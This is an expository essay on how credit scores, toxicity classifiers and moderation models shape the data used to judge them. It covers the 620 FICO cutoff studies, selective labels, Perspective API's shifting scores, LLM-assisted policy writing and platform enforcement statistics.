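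The written rules did not define creditworthiness by the score alone. The Federal Reserve guidance calls its list "illustrative rather than exhaustive" and accepts other scores that indicate an equivalent probability of default. Fannie Mae told lenders they could approve applicants with scores below 620 who had compensating strengths. But investors who bought thousands of loans saw the scores, not the underwriters' reasons. To them, two borrowers with the same score and loan terms were equally creditworthy, even if a loan officer had met both and trusted only one. Fannie Mae later removed FICO scores from its software's risk calculation but still required lenders to submit them. Poon takes this as strong evidence that buyers needed the score to compare loans from different companies.

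### What happened at 620

Economists can use a fixed cutoff to compare people just above and below it. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2007) does this with more than a million subprime home loans from 2001 to 2006 that lenders had sold to investors. An applicant with a score of 619 poses almost the same risk as one with 621. But if investors preferred loans at 620 or above, a lender could sell the second applicant's loan more easily and so had less reason to check that borrower carefully.

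The study concentrated on low-documentation loans, for which borrowers gave no proof of income. There were about twice as many of these loans just above a score of 620 as just below it. Interest rates, loan size relative to home value, and typical neighbourhood income did not jump at 620. But lenders changed their behaviour there because of the score, and loans just above 620 defaulted more often than loans just below it, even though the borrowers had higher scores. The difference was roughly 0.5 to 1 percentage points within two years, or 10% to 25% of the average default rate of about 5%.

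For comparison, the number of fully documented loans doubled at a different score, 600, but their default rate did not change significantly there. The borrower's income and assets were already documented, so a careless lender would miss less. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders who could sell loans easily had put less effort into gathering what economists call soft information, meaning facts that are hard to document and pass on to a buyer, such as how secure someone's job is.

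Bubb and Kaufman accept the jump but dispute the explanation. The main data contained only loans that lenders had sold, so it could not show whether the chance of a sale rose at 620. Bubb and Kaufman used records that also covered loans lenders had kept. They found jumps in lending and default at both 620 and 660, but no matching jump in the share of loans sold. They argue that lenders screened applicants below 620 more closely because Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae had told them to. The two companies' underwriting software also made lenders more likely to review those applicants by hand.

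This explanation works even for a lender that keeps every loan. Suppose an extra check costs 1% of the loan and catches half of the applicants who would default, and that defaulters repay nothing. Among 1,000 applicants of whom 20 would default, the checks cost as much as 10 loans and prevent 10 losses, so they break even. A sensible lender will set its cutoff score at this level of risk, checking applicants who score below it and approving those above it unchecked. Just below the cutoff, it makes about 990 loans and 10 default, or 1%, while just above it, it makes 1,000 loans and 20 default, or 2%. The default rate therefore doubles at the cutoff, even though the applicants on either side are almost identical.

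The two sides also disagree about Georgia and New Jersey, which briefly had strict laws against predatory lending. Keys and colleagues found that the jumps at 620 shrank while the laws made loans harder to sell. Bubb and Kaufman reply that the laws aimed to reduce defaults directly and had no effect on the share of loans sold. Keys, Seru and Vig (*Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, 2012) used data on both sold and unsold loans, and again found that securitisation had affected how lenders screened low-documentation subprime borrowers. The cause of the jump remains disputed, but on either account lenders found out less about people just above 620 than about people just below it, and this changed the risk that the score stood for.

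### Why default models underpredicted defaults

The relationship between credit score and risk can change over time as well as at a cutoff score. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, explain how it changed as lenders sold more of their loans.

A lender that plans to keep a loan has good reason to look beyond the score in doubtful cases, because it will bear the loss if the borrower defaults. If the lender plans to sell the loan, the buyer will see only recorded variables, such as the score and the loan-to-value ratio (the size of the loan relative to the value of the home). The buyer cannot verify soft information, such as what the lender learned in an interview, so the price is the same whether or not the interview took place. A lender that turns away a bad risk with a good score loses a sale and gains nothing. Buyers expect this and pay less for all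 such loans, so the lender has no reason to spend money on soft information. It ends up approving people it would once have rejected, who have the same scores as people it would have approved anyway.

A model fitted to earlier loans cannot detect this change. In the example above, a lender that checks applicants near the line records a default rate of 1%. If it stops checking them, 2% will default, but the model will still predict 1% because the scores have not changed and the model was fitted to borrowers whom a loan officer had also vetted.

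Rajan and colleagues tested the idea on subprime loans from 1997 to 2006. In 1997 the FICO score and the loan-to-value ratio explained only 3% of the variation in interest rates. By 2006 they explained almost 50%, which suggests that lenders were giving much less weight to anything else. A default model fitted to loans from 1997 to 2000 underpredicted defaults on later loans, and its errors grew as lenders sold more of their loans. The errors were largest where soft information should have mattered most, among borrowers with low scores, little documentation or large loans relative to the value of their homes. Within the early period, a model fitted to the first loans predicted defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000 with an average error of about zero. In a later version of the paper, Seru, Rajan and Vig (2015) add that the interest rate on a loan became a worse predictor of default as securitisation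 increased.

Falling house prices, the obvious alternative explanation, cannot account for all of the error, since the model also underpredicted defaults on loans made between 2001 and 2004, while prices were rising. When Rajan and colleagues kept refitting the model to newer loans and allowed for changes in house prices, about half of the error remained. Lost soft information is still only part of the explanation, because these adjustments removed the other half and default models have also failed in a period when private securitisation hardly existed.

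The mistake mattered in practice because investors and rating agencies relied on such models to value securities. In November 2007, after the subprime crisis had begun, Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%. Rajan and colleagues see the episode as a case of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a statistical relationship may break down once people change their behaviour. They add that regulations based on these models have the same weakness.

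### The applicants who never appear as errors

These studies included only loans that a lender had approved, which creates the problem of selective labels. Suppose a bank uses a score to decide on 1,000 applications. It approves 600 and rejects 400, including 100 from recent immigrants with short credit histories. The table shows what each group would do with a loan.

| Group | Would repay | Would default | What the bank can see |
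|---|---|---|---|
| 600 approved applicants | 540 | 60 | All 600 outcomes |
| 100 rejected immigrants | 90 | 10 | Nothing |
| 300 other rejected applicants | 120 | 180 | Nothing |

In the bank's records, the score was correct for 90% of the people it had cleared for a loan. It was correct for only 73% of all applicants, counting the 540 who repaid and the 190 rejected applicants who would have defaulted. The bank can find its 60 bad loans but not the 210 people it wrongly turned away. It also can't learn from its records that the rejected immigrants would have defaulted at the same 10% rate as the approved customers.

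Retraining does not help, because the 600 approved loans include no examples of whether these immigrants would repay. If the bank instead counts every rejected applicant as a defaulter, the new model will learn to predict that these immigrants never repay.

The same gap can be harder to notice in medicine when doctors investigate only the patients a classifier has flagged. A rejected applicant has no repayment record, but a patient nobody investigated may appear in the data as healthy.

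### Testing a score on people it would reject

Lenders have long tried to estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved, a practice called reject inference. Researchers can rarely tell whether it works, because they usually have only approved customers to test it on. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have rejected. In this random group, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 applicants approved in the usual way. The usual selection had kept out many bad risks, so approved customers were a poor guide to applicants in general.

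The researchers first tried to train a better scorecard, as lenders call a scoring model. Ignoring rejected applicants gave an AUC of 0.80. Counting them all as defaulters lowered it to 0.67, the worst result of the ten approaches they compared. Their own method did best. It used a simple model to label some of the rejected applicants, leaving out those most unlike the approved customers, and added these labels to the training data. This raised the AUC to 0.82. Among the applicants the scorecard ranked safest, the share of bad loans fell from about 24% to 22%.

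They gained more by changing how they evaluated the scorecard. For each rejected applicant, they took the probability of default from an existing score and randomly drew an imaginary outcome with that probability. They then measured the new scorecard's performance on approved and rejected applicants together, repeated the process many times and averaged the results. Their estimate of the scorecard's AUC was typically off by 0.12 when they tested it on approved customers alone, and by 0.01 when they included the imaginary outcomes.

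This is partly circular, since an old score's outputs stand in for the missing outcomes. It still works better than ignoring the rejected applicants, because the old score contains some real information about them. But if the old score wrongly rates a group as bad risks, such as the immigrants in the example, the imaginary outcomes will repeat the mistake, and only real loans to such people can reveal it. Kozodoi and colleagues also needed the random approvals to show that their method was accurate.

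They estimate that a lender who used this evaluation to decide what share of applicants to accept could increase its profit by about 8%, or $29.27 a loan. Better training would add only $2.97 a loan. They calculated these figures from assumed loan terms, including an average loan of $375 and a loss of half the amount owed on each default, not from Monedo's accounts. But random approvals are expensive. If the random group had defaulted at the same rate as the usual customers, Monedo would have had about 530 fewer bad loans. A lender can limit the cost by making fewer and smaller random loans.

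### Does a bad score cause default?

Repayment would be a much weaker check if low scores themselves made people default, as in the performative predictions described earlier. This could happen, for example, because lenders charge people with low scores more interest, and larger payments are harder to keep up with.

Larger payments make default more likely. In *Payment Size, Negative Equity, and Mortgage Default*, Andreas Fuster and Paul Willen (2017) studied borrowers whose adjustable mortgage rates had fallen substantially, and estimated that halving the payment more than halves the rate at which borrowers fall behind. A lender that charges more because it expects default will therefore cause some of the defaults it expected.

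A rough calculation suggests that higher interest rates are not the main reason scores predict default. On a 30-year mortgage of $200,000, the monthly payment is about $1,199 at 6% interest and $1,468 at 8%, or 22% more. If raising payments has an effect proportional to that of lowering them, the higher rate might increase the number of borrowers who fall behind by a quarter or somewhat more. Albanesi and Vamossy report that 22% of borrowers with "near prime" scores default within two years, compared with 44% in the "subprime" band just below. Interest rates could explain part of that doubling but probably not most of it. The comparison is loose because the default rates cover every kind of debt, not just mortgages.

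Credit records can also affect whether people repay their debts. US credit bureaus must delete a bankruptcy after ten years. In *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?* (2004), David Musto found that people's scores and access to credit rose after the deletion, but that they were later more likely to default. If a bad record were the main cause of default, deleting it should have made default less likely. In Sweden, however, Marieke Bos, Emily Breza and Andres Liberman found in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (2018) that people whose past defaults stayed on record for longer earned less and were less likely to have a job. Losing income makes debts harder to repay, so a bad record can harm people even though a clean one can lead them to borrow too much.

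### How well scores track default

Albanesi and Vamossy tested how well a widely used credit score predicted default, using records from the credit bureau Experian for a million US households between 2004 and 2015. They defined default as falling at least 90 days behind on any debt within two years. The score's average AUC was about 0.85, although it dropped notably during the 2007–2009 crisis. A machine-learning model they built from the same kind of information reached 0.91 and stayed stable. Default rates also fell from each of the score's lower bands to the next, from 68% for "deep subprime" borrowers to 44% for subprime and 22% for near prime.

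The credit score was much less reliable for individuals. Albanesi and Vamossy estimate that it put 41% of consumers in the wrong risk band, including 70% of those classified as near prime. Of the borrowers classified as subprime, 22% behaved like near prime borrowers and 15% like deep subprime ones. These figures depend on the researchers' method, because nobody can observe one person's probability of default. But they show why a rule based on a band of scores can be right on average and still misclassify many of the people it covers.

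Some of the errors seem to come from the weight the score gives to the length of a person's credit history, which accounts for 15% of the variation in scores but only 8% of the variation in the new model's rankings. Young people and people on low incomes often have short histories, and the new model generally ranked them higher than the score did. It also improved accuracy more for them than for other borrowers.

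This comparison was possible because repayment is a recorded event. A researcher can take scores from 2006 and look up who had missed payments by 2008, and the payment records do not depend on the scores. Content moderation has no equivalent, because whether a comment is toxic remains a judgement no matter how much time passes.

Default still has to be defined, and definitions vary. Monedo counted borrowers who were three months behind, while Keys and colleagues mainly counted loans that were 60 days late. Lenders can also delay a default by letting a borrower skip payments. But researchers can state such choices in advance and recalculate the results under a different definition. Selective labels are the more serious limit. Albanesi and Vamossy could include people whom one lender had rejected if they had other debts, but could not learn whether those people would have repaid the loan they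 didn't get.

### Which score, and which records

The use of the 620 cutoff kept changing after the crisis. Bubb and Kaufman point out that Fannie Mae had no minimum score until 2008, so 620 began as a reason to look more closely at a loan and only later became a condition for buying many loans. In November 2025 Fannie Mae dropped its 620 minimum for loans that lenders assess with its software, which does its own, broader risk analysis.

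The score is changing too. For about two decades, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac relied on older versions of the FICO score. In July 2025 their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, announced that lenders could use a competing score, VantageScore 4.0, for loans they sell to the two companies. VantageScore 4.0 considers how a borrower's balances have changed over time and can count rent and utility payments that appear in the credit file. A tenant who has always paid on time but has borrowed little might therefore look more creditworthy to a lender as soon as the lender switches scores.

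This makes rules based on a single number harder to interpret. A 660 can correspond to different risks on two scores that both run from 300 to 850, so a rule must either name the score or state the risk. The Federal Reserve revised its subprime guidance on 2 June 2026, but only to remove references to reputational risk. It kept the 660 example and the allowance for equivalent scores.

The same score can change meaning when the records behind it change. The three main US credit bureaus removed paid medical debts from credit reports in 2022 and medical debts under $500 in 2023. Some people's scores could rise as a result, even if they borrowed and repaid just as they had before. Anyone comparing the number of "subprime" borrowers before and after these changes would need to recalculate the old scores without those debts.

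## How did content classifiers come to define what platforms police?

No later event settles whether a comment was toxic, so websites and researchers who wanted a consistent answer often turned to the same tool, Perspective API. This free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, takes a piece of text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service, launched in 2017, processed 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives the service's last day as 31 December 2026 and offers users no direct help in moving to another tool.

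### An "and" that became an "or"

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also "likely to make people leave a discussion". *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) quotes the instructions given to the people who labelled the training data. Under those instructions, a comment was toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, or if it was "otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". If a football fan calls a referee an idiot in a thread where everyone is doing the same, the comment is rude but unlikely to drive anyone away. It is toxic under the annotators' instructions but probably not under the public definition.

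The annotators were crowdworkers, who rated comments on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten people rated each comment without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into one label. The annotators could not have been influenced by Perspective scores, which did not exist yet, so the first model imitated human judgements, but the annotators were not judging what Jigsaw said it measured.

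The public definition also depends on a doubtful assumption about how people react. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. The same post can evidently repel some readers and hold the attention of others, so a single score for the text cannot measure its effect on a discussion.

Websites decided for themselves how to use the scores. Some showed them to moderators, some warned commenters before they posted, and others published low-scoring comments without human review. Jigsaw advised against fully automatic moderation. The score estimates how likely a reader is to see a comment as toxic, so a comment that scores 0.9 is not necessarily more severe than one that scores 0.6.

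Jigsaw also offered scores based on the standards of The New York Times, which shared 16 million moderated comments going back to 2007, along with the tags its moderators had used when rejecting them. One score estimates how likely the Times would be to reject a comment, and Rieder and Skop found that other news sites used it to promote high-quality discussion. Bassey Etim, a former community editor at the Times, recalled that moderators had tagged most rejected comments "inflammatory", and that they would have used finer categories had they known the tags would train a model.

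### One scorer for labels, filters and grades

Researchers depended on Perspective even more than websites did, because many had no moderators. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 18 critiques. Of the rest, 83 mainly tested Perspective against other classifiers or human labels, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 61 used it to evaluate language models, and 29 used it to filter language models' training text.

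The last two uses can become circular when a developer combines them. Research has found that Perspective disproportionately flags harmless posts in African-American English. A developer who filters training text with it will remove many such posts, so the finished model will have seen less of the dialect and may write less of it. If the developer then grades the model's output with Perspective, the model will get a better score partly because its output contains less of the dialect that Perspective wrongly flags. The score can't show that the filter removed harmless posts, because Perspective makes the same mistakes when it grades.

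Researchers also used Perspective's scores to label texts as toxic or harmless, applying a cut-off such as 0.7 that papers often did not report. They trained new classifiers and text generators on those labels, then tested these models against Perspective or against benchmarks it had labelled. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the field's working definition of toxicity "collapsed into a single system's decision threshold".

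That conclusion goes somewhat further than their evidence. They wrote a position paper arguing that researchers should build and govern their own measuring tools, and they acknowledge that the claim about a self-reinforcing loop rests on qualitative evidence and the literature search. They did not measure how much bias each step adds. Their review also assigned each paper only one type of use, so the counts cannot show how many language models went through both the filter and the grading.

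People also kept checking Perspective against standards independent of its own scores. In one study of tweets by members of Congress, its F1 against human labels for political incivility never exceeded 0.33 at any cut-off. Some of that disagreement arises because incivility and toxicity are different constructs, but the comparison did expose a misuse of the tool. Jigsaw itself published early tests in which the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Perspective's faults are unusually well documented partly because Jigsaw was more open than its competitors. Perspective still detected hate speech better than academic models in real-world tests.

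### The same text with new scores

Jigsaw retrained Perspective over the years to correct its weaknesses, often without telling users. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Its creators had used Perspective to select 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They split each sentence in two so that a language model could continue the first half, called the prompt, and Perspective could score the continuation.

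Pozzobon and colleagues ran the same text through Perspective again in February 2023, more than two years after the original scoring. They report that the number of toxic prompts, those scoring above 0.5, fell by 49%, though their counts of 21,744 before and 11,676 after give a fall of 46%. Only 232 prompts changed from harmless to toxic. The number of full sentences scoring in the top quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

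The new scores also changed the rankings in HELM, a Stanford University benchmark that ranked 37 language models by how often they produced toxic text. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the models' existing answers in April 2023, when HELM was about six months old, 13 models got a different result and 24 changed places. Most of the differences were small, and the least toxic models stayed near the top, but one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

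These results show that the measure was unstable, but they don't show which version was better. If the old version had flagged harmless mentions of gay people or Muslims, a fall in the number of prompts rated toxic could be an improvement. The public definition had hardly changed, so users had no new wording to compare with the old.

Mixing versions could also mislead researchers. Many kept the published scores for the prompts and used the new version only to score the models' continuations, so their "toxic" prompts still included about 10,000 that the new version scored as non-toxic. Milder prompts tend to draw milder continuations, which probably explains why models looked less toxic under this method than when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored everything.

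After Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to rescore text with it. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets, which will preserve a record of one version. Researchers who switch to Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, will still be using much of Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, because Detoxify was trained on the labelled comments that Jigsaw released for public competitions.

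### Rewriting a rule with GPT-4

Perspective's users could not edit its definition of toxicity. Language models seem to solve this problem, because a platform can write its own policy and ask the model to apply it. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes how to write such a policy with the model's help:

1. Policy experts write a guideline and label a small set of examples according to it.
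2. GPT-4 labels the same examples from the guideline, without seeing the experts' answers.
3. The experts look at the disagreements, ask GPT-4 for the reasoning behind its labels, and clarify the guideline where it is ambiguous.

The experts repeat the last two steps until they are satisfied. OpenAI says this cuts the time to develop a policy from months to hours. It also hopes to reduce moderators' exposure to disturbing material. A platform can then use GPT-4's labels to train a smaller, cheaper classifier.

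Suppose a rule bans insults against religious groups. An expert allows a post that quotes such an insult to condemn it, but GPT-4 flags the post. The rule didn't mention quotations, and colleagues who had discussed it together may never have noticed the gap. Adding an exception for condemnation repairs the rule by putting into words what the expert already meant. The expert's label stays the same, and a newly hired moderator can now apply the rule more accurately.

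Suppose the expert flags a post that mocks the group with sarcastic praise, but GPT-4 allows it. The team rewords the rule several times, and GPT-4 still misses the sarcasm. If the team then fits the rule to the model by limiting it to literal insults, GPT-4's labels will match the expert's more often, but the platform will permit mockery it had meant to ban.

The difference shows most clearly in the experts' original labels. If only the wording has changed, the policy still means the same thing on those examples. An expert may reasonably change a label after noticing a plain mistake while reading GPT-4's reasoning, but should be able to defend the new label without mentioning what GPT-4 can or cannot do. The team could also give the new rule and some fresh posts to people who have not seen GPT-4's answers. If the rule is clearer, these people should match the experts' intentions more often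 than they did with the old wording. OpenAI's three steps include no such test. Agreement on the original examples will overstate how well the policy works, because the experts have revised it to fit them.

Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, left the official policy text and a set of human labels unchanged and had one language model write a "playbook" of about ten extra rules based on another model's errors. On posts from HateXplain, a public hate-speech dataset, the playbook raised accuracy from 60.2% to 68.6%. Among posts that mentioned a protected group but were not hateful, the share that the model classified as hate speech fell from 41% to 17%.

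On a second dataset, accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, but the share of such posts wrongly called hate speech also rose, from 7% to 19%. That increase was from two posts to five out of 27, so chance could explain it. Fixed labels stop a team from changing definitions to make its errors count as correct, though the playbook will also reproduce any mistakes in the labels. The official policy stayed the same, but on HateXplain the model cited a rule from the playbook for 99.6% of its decisions, so anyone who wanted to know what the system treated as hate speech would have to read the playbook.

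### Do models follow a changed policy?

A platform that can rewrite its policy still needs a model that will apply the new version. *Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on medical claims and possible hate speech. The researchers first asked each model whether to remove or allow 500 items of each kind, without giving it any policy. The models already applied different standards, with Llama removing 31% of the medical claims and Mistral 62%. A platform that leaves its rule vague will therefore get the existing standard of the model it uses.

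Barreto and colleagues then gave the models a looser or a stricter policy and counted how many decisions changed. With the looser policies, the models reversed between 51% and 80% of their removals. With the stricter ones, they reversed between 10% and 67% of their decisions to allow content. The lowest figure was for Llama on medical claims, which suggests that it had a strong tendency to keep allowing claims it had first accepted.

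However, these figures probably overstate the models' resistance. For each model, the two sets of "conflicting" items add up to all 500, so they appear to include items that the new policy would not treat differently. Llama, for example, had allowed 127 of the hate-speech posts. The published percentages imply that human annotators had marked 99 of these as neither hateful nor offensive. A stricter rule against offensive language should presumably still allow those 99.

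With only a written instruction to apply the stricter rule, Llama reversed 48% of the 127 decisions. After Barreto and colleagues trained it further on examples of the rule, it reversed only 21%, which they count as a worse result. But the trained model seems to have followed the rule fairly well, since it changed its decision on about 22 of the 28 hateful or offensive posts and on only about 5 of the 99 harmless ones. With the written instruction alone, at least 33 of the reversals must have been on harmless posts. The experiment does show that the model kept its old decision on some posts that the new rule covered, but the overall reversal rates are a poor measure of how often this happens.

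*To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) tested whether models agree more with human labels when they also receive the definition behind those labels. It compared seven models on four hate-speech datasets, each with its own definition. Across the 28 comparisons, adding the definition significantly improved agreement in 8, reduced it in 8, and made no clear difference in 12. Definitions changed up to 28% of a model's decisions, so the models were not simply ignoring them. In one case, adding the definition corrected 7% of the decisions but introduced errors in 14%. Even CoPE, a model built to apply whatever policy it receives, agreed less with the labels on three of the four datasets when given the definition.

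The human annotators may not have applied the definitions faithfully, so a model that disagrees with their labels has not necessarily applied the definition badly. In Perspective's case, for example, a model that followed Jigsaw's public definition exactly would disagree with Jigsaw's own labels on every comment that was rude but unlikely to drive anyone away. Paschalides and colleagues also distinguish agreeing with labels from adhering to a policy. For HateXplain, whose creators had not fully documented a definition, they had to use one from a related dataset. They suggest having people label the same texts under several definitions, with a separate answer for each criterion. This would show whether a disagreement came from the model or from a gap between the policy and the labels.

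### Reclaimed slurs

Members of a group may use a slur with pride or affection, so a moderator who judges by the word alone will silence the people the rule was meant to protect. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested Perspective and eight newer systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post.

None of the systems agreed reliably with the community's majority view. Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and nearly every system did worse than chance on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed. Systems built for moderation did no better as a group than general language models. WildGuard, one of the moderation systems, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, although its developers designed it to check requests to chatbots, not posts between people.

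Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions. Four of the systems improved and two got worse. Google's ShieldGemma improved most, with its F1 for recognising reclaimed use rising from 0.45 to 0.64. But the definitions lowered its estimated probability of a violation for both kinds of post, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed use and 0.06 for derogatory use. A platform that made this change would wrongly remove fewer posts but probably miss more abuse.

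The definitions had a clearer effect on the systems' explanations. Terms from the new instructions, such as "camaraderie" and "low opinion", became prominent in them. "Reclamatory", which appeared only in the new instructions, even became the most characteristic word in explanations of why a use of the n-word was derogatory. An explanation that quotes the policy is therefore weak evidence that the policy determined the decision. This matters for OpenAI's procedure because experts revise rules partly based on GPT-4's stated reasons.

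The test was hard because the annotators answered assuming that the author belonged to the group, which a platform often cannot know. The general models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also now old, and newer ones may do better. But a clearer definition of reclaimed use will not give any model information about who wrote the post.

### What a proactive rate leaves out

Platforms publish statistics that seem to show how well their classifiers enforce the rules. For years Facebook emphasised its proactive rate, the share of removed content that its systems found before users reported it. *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) reports that the rate for hate speech rose from 23.6%, when the company began publishing it, to more than 97%. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that Mark Zuckerberg told Congress the company removed 94% of the hate speech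 it found.

Internal estimates that leaked in 2021 were far lower. According to Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, a senior engineer estimated in mid-2019 that automated systems removed posts accounting for 2% of hate speech views on Facebook. In March 2021 another team put the figure at 3% to 5%. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* quotes another internal document, which said the company deleted less than 5% of the hate speech people posted and called even that estimate optimistic.

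The public and internal figures can all be correct because they are shares of different totals. Suppose people post 10,000 hateful messages. Software finds 485 of them, users report another 15, and the platform removes all 500. The proactive rate is 485 out of 500, or 97%, even though the platform removed only 5% of the hate speech, because the rate leaves out the 9,500 messages that stayed up.

The rate can also rise while enforcement gets worse. If the platform makes reporting harder and user reports lead to only 5 removals instead of 15, the rate climbs to 99% even though more hate speech stays up. Something similar seems to have happened at Facebook. The leaked documents show that it cut the time reviewers spent on users' hate speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints, which made its AI look more successful than it was.

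Wrong removals can raise the rate too. If the software in the example also deletes 500 harmless posts before anyone reports them, the platform will have found 985 of the 1,000 removed posts by itself, or 98.5%. In effect, the statistic counts each of the classifier's removals as a success unless someone reverses it.

Rosen, Facebook's vice-president of integrity, acknowledged that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". He argued that critics who looked only at removals ignored the posts that Facebook showed to fewer people because its systems could not classify them confidently enough to delete them. He preferred to judge the company by prevalence, the percentage of content views that are of violating content. For hate speech, prevalence was about 0.05%, and it had fallen by almost half in nine months.

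### Prevalence and error rates

Prevalence is a better measure because it covers what the classifier missed. To estimate it, a platform has reviewers label a sample of what users saw, so the estimate depends on their labels. In the third quarter of 2025, prevalence rose for nudity and violent content on Facebook and Instagram, and for bullying on Facebook. In a report quoted by The Post Millennial, Meta attributed this largely to better reviewer training and new workflows that changed how samples were labelled. Users may therefore have seen much the same posts as before.

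A new policy can change prevalence in the same way. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes outside research that found a sharp increase in abuse, while Meta said its own data showed that hate speech prevalence stayed stable throughout 2025. The two sides may have looked at different posts. But Meta had also rewritten its hate-speech rules to allow posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people, as Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports. Posts that no longer break the rules no longer count towards prevalence, so prevalence could be stable under the new rules even if it would have risen under the old ones.

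Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) also gives precision, the share of removals that were correct. It was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so roughly one removal in twelve was wrong. The error rate again depends heavily on the total used to calculate it. In late 2025 Meta reported that about one in ten of its removals was a mistake, and that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people published. Both figures count the same mistakes and leave out violating posts that stayed up.

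The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) announced that Meta would publish these reports twice a year from 2026, to match the Act's reporting schedule. The Act gives no formula for the error rate, which can vary greatly depending on how it is calculated.

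A platform could estimate how often its software wrongly removes posts by counting successful appeals. Suppose the software removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If only 20 of the 100 users affected appeal and reviewers restore 15 of the posts, the error rate based on appeals is 1.5%, although the true rate is 10%. The appeals figure leaves out wrongly removed posts whose users don't appeal. Reviewers who see the software's decision may also be reluctant to overrule it. If people re-examined a random sample of the removals without seeing that decision, they could estimate the true rate directly. To find missed violations, they would also need to sample posts the software had left up.

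Language models are now entering this part of the process too. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that the company is using AI to help measure the prevalence of violating content, and that its next reports will reflect this. A good model could label far larger samples than people can, which would make estimates for rare violations less noisy. It could also apply the same standard each quarter, which would avoid jumps like the one after the new reviewer training.

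The measuring model may miss the same kinds of hate speech as the model that enforces the rules. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 views are of hate speech that enforcement has missed, and 8 of those 10 involve coded language. If the measuring model also fails to recognise the code, the measured prevalence will be 2 in 10,000. If coded language then spread because plain insults get deleted, the true prevalence would rise while the published figure stayed low. Meta could detect this only if people who knew the code still labelled part of the sample without the model's help.

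## What happens when a model is retrained on data it has shaped?

Owners of classifiers usually retrain them as new data come in, because language, patients and rules change. If people saw the old model's output while labelling, or acted on its predictions, the old model has influenced some of the new data. Retraining may then correct its errors, preserve them or make them worse.

### Two boundaries that converge

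The following illustration is invented. A scale runs from 0 for the mildest comments to 100 for the most abusive. Moderators judging alone call a comment toxic from 50 upwards, while the model's boundary is 70. Each round of retraining moves the two boundaries like this:

New model boundary = human boundary + a × (model boundary − human boundary)

New human boundary = human boundary + b × (model boundary − human boundary)

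The number a measures how far the labels move towards the model when moderators can see its output. Engineers fit the new model to those labels, so the labels determine its boundary. The number b measures how far the moderators' own standard, the one they would apply with the output hidden, moves in the same round.

If a is 0.9 and b is 0, the labels put the boundary at 68, and so does the new model. After ten rounds of retraining, the model's boundary is at about 57 and still moving towards 50. Heavy adoption slows this correction, but the boundary would stay at 70 only if adoption were complete.

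If b is 0.1 instead, the first round leaves the model at 68 and the moderators at 52. The gap shrinks by a fifth each round until both settle at 60. They now agree perfectly, even when the moderators label blind, but the moderators accept comments between 50 and 60 that they once called toxic. In general, the two boundaries settle at:

[b × 70 + (1 − a) × 50] / (1 − a + b)

This is an average of the two starting points, with the model's weighted by b and the moderators' by 1 − a. With a at 0.9 and b at 0.01, the result is about 51.8. With a at 0.99 and the same b, it is 60 again, but only after many more rounds. A very small shift in people's standards can therefore matter if they rarely overrule the model. Without any such shift, the model's influence on the labels wears off.

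The experiments with the invented disease and the sad faces suggest that b can be above zero, but real moderators have written rules and training that may pull them back. If a refresher course also moved them 5% of the way back to 50 each round, both boundaries would eventually return to 50, but with a at 0.9 and b at 0.1, the moderators' boundary would first drift to about 57.

### Stable models and good models

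Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues set out a general theory of such loops in 2020, in *Performative Prediction*. A developer normally looks for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed body of data. In their theory, the data depend on which model is in use. They write θ for the model's settings, D(θ) for the data that arise once people use that model, and ℓ for the loss, a measure of error. They then distinguish two kinds of model:

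- A stable model has the lowest loss on the data that it brings about itself. In symbols, θ* is stable if no θ gives a lower average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ*).
- An optimal model has the lowest loss when every model faces the data that it would bring about. It minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ).

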